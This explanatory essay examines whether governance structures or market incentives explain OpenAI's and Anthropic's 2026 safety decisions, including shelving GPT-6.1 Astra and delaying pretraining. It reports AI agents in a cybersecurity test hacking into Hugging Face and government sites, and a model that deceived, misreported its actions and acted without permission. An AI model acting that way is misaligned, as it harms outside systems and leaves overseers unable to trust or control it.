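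That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal AI agents that were meant to be completing a cybersecurity test hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, the journalist Seetharaman reported. In early August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It expanded its tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). At the time, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

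These precautions kept the model off the market only briefly, and OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described stronger protections against harmful use.

On 28 September OpenAI scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual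 developer conference, where it had often shown new products. Mint called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

OpenAI made this decision eleven months after it removed its return caps. A company can therefore make a costly safety decision without a cap, although a cap might still make such decisions easier. The OpenAI Foundation had the power to replace every director, but the press accounts attribute the decision to the company's own standards and tests, not to an order from the foundation.

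Anthropic's delay came earlier in the making of a model. The company postponed pretraining, the first large stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft and to make the model follow human intentions more reliably. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to a September essay that had called for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that no security incident had prompted it, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader commented there that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work, which may be a larger sacrifice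 than the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The essay accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company still released its products on time. A new model went on sale ten days before the listing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out. The rise may be weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock at the end of the same day.

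Anthropic had probably sacrificed more earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long could use up much of one company's lead but barely change when the world first faces a dangerous system, since competitors keep working. The delay's effect on security could matter more, if the extra weeks prevent theft of the model.

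### Why the effect of the terms is hard to isolate

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differed less than the companies' histories suggest. Both were public benefit corporations with no cap on investors' returns, and each had a body outside its ordinary shareholders with power over most board seats. The largest remaining difference was that OpenAI's foundation owned a stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while Anthropic's trustees had no stake. Because both companies had an outside body of this kind, comparing them can't show what such a body contributes.

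Comparing OpenAI with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of investment terms either. Its most visible restraint came after it removed the caps on investors' returns, but removing them probably didn't make it more careful. By then, its models had become far better at hacking, and its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It was also preparing to list its shares and had publicly backed a slower pace of development.

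Founders who fear powerful AI are more likely to adopt unusual terms, and they might have been just as careful under ordinary ones. If so, a strong link between mission stewards and cautious companies would reflect the founders' beliefs rather than any effect of the stewards.

Companies also copy one another. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. If Anthropic's trust had made it more careful, and OpenAI then became more careful to avoid losing staff, the two would behave alike and an outsider would wrongly conclude that the trust had no effect. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's practices are worth copying, and thinks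 the same strategy encourages everyone to race.

A steward's power might also affect decisions without leaving visible evidence. Managers who know that trustees could replace the board may never propose a release the trustees would strongly oppose, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a steward who does nothing. In the ECGI article, however, Weiss suggests that such structures may be better at advertising a commitment to safety than at enforcing it.

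Board minutes could settle some of this if they showed that directors chosen by a steward had stopped a release that managers wanted. It would also help to compare what two companies did after getting the same alarming test result, if only one of them had a steward. Neither kind of evidence is public, so the terms may or may not have mattered in 2026.

### When customers pay for safety

A simpler explanation for the 2026 decisions may be that unsafe products sell badly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how this could lead a company that cares only about profit to invest in safety. In its model, one AI supplier sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers and it may have to pay a penalty. The agencies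 will therefore pay more for a safer chatbot, which gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even though it bears none of the cost of accidents.

The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses decide whether to do further safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Each business's cost per unit of output is:

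cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how expensive accidents are. The supplier's safety data is *n*, including what it starts with, and the business's own is *k*. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data helps a particular business less than its own data does. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is ½, four times as much effective data halves the accident cost.

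When the supplier invests more in safety, the businesses invest less, but the combined level of safety does not fall. Competition also pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, as each tries to take sales from the others. But the supplier may spend too little. Suppose an extra round of safety training would cost the supplier $6m and save ten businesses $1m each. The training is worth doing because the total savings of $10m exceed its cost. But if the supplier can recover only 40% of the savings through higher fees, it earns $4m and doesn't do the training. If it can recover 70%, it earns $7m and goes ahead. This example ignores competition between the businesses.

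More customers strengthen the supplier's motive to invest, because one round of training serves them all. Fiercer competition among those customers can weaken it by reducing the profits they use to pay the supplier. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum standard never lowers the combined investment as long as everyone stays in the market. If the standard is too strict, the supplier may leave or its customers may stop using the AI.

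These results are theoretical and rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the businesses are identical, that none can use AI to drive the others out of the market, and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The main version has only one supplier, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, because training already aims for the best balance between safety and usefulness. That balance can be hard to find in practice. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had to keep its models within their permissions without making them give up too easily.

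Even so, the market explanation fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra well. A business that uses an AI agent needs to know what the agent has done and to trust it to stay within its instructions. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers, and it could have lost some of those customers by releasing a model that failed on both counts. An ordinary company with ordinary investors might have shelved the model too. The explanation fits Anthropic's delay less well, because customers can't see how well a company guards its weights. But a stolen model could help a competitor, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to guard its weights.

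### Harms that customers do not pay for

Tsoy's model covers common, limited errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The profit motive to prevent a catastrophe is weak, because the damage may far exceed what the company could pay.

Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. In the launch example, they might pay to avoid failures that hurt their own business, but not to prevent the expected $100m of damage to outsiders. Lawsuits and regulation can shift some of that cost to customers, but not when the harm is too widely spread or too hard to trace to a particular model.

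Demand from some customers gives AI companies a reason to weaken safeguards. A criminal who plans to break into computer networks, for example, would pay more for a model without them. Honest customers may also dislike safeguards that often block legitimate work.

The motive is also weak before a product goes on sale. Many of the publicly known incidents of 2026 involved internal OpenAI models the company never intended to release, according to Mint. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian government and the United Nations found that OpenAI's agents had used similar methods to get into their websites. No customer had bought those agents, so none could demand a safer version or switch suppliers over their failures. A safety covenant that applies only when a company releases a model, like the earlier worked example, would not have covered them either.
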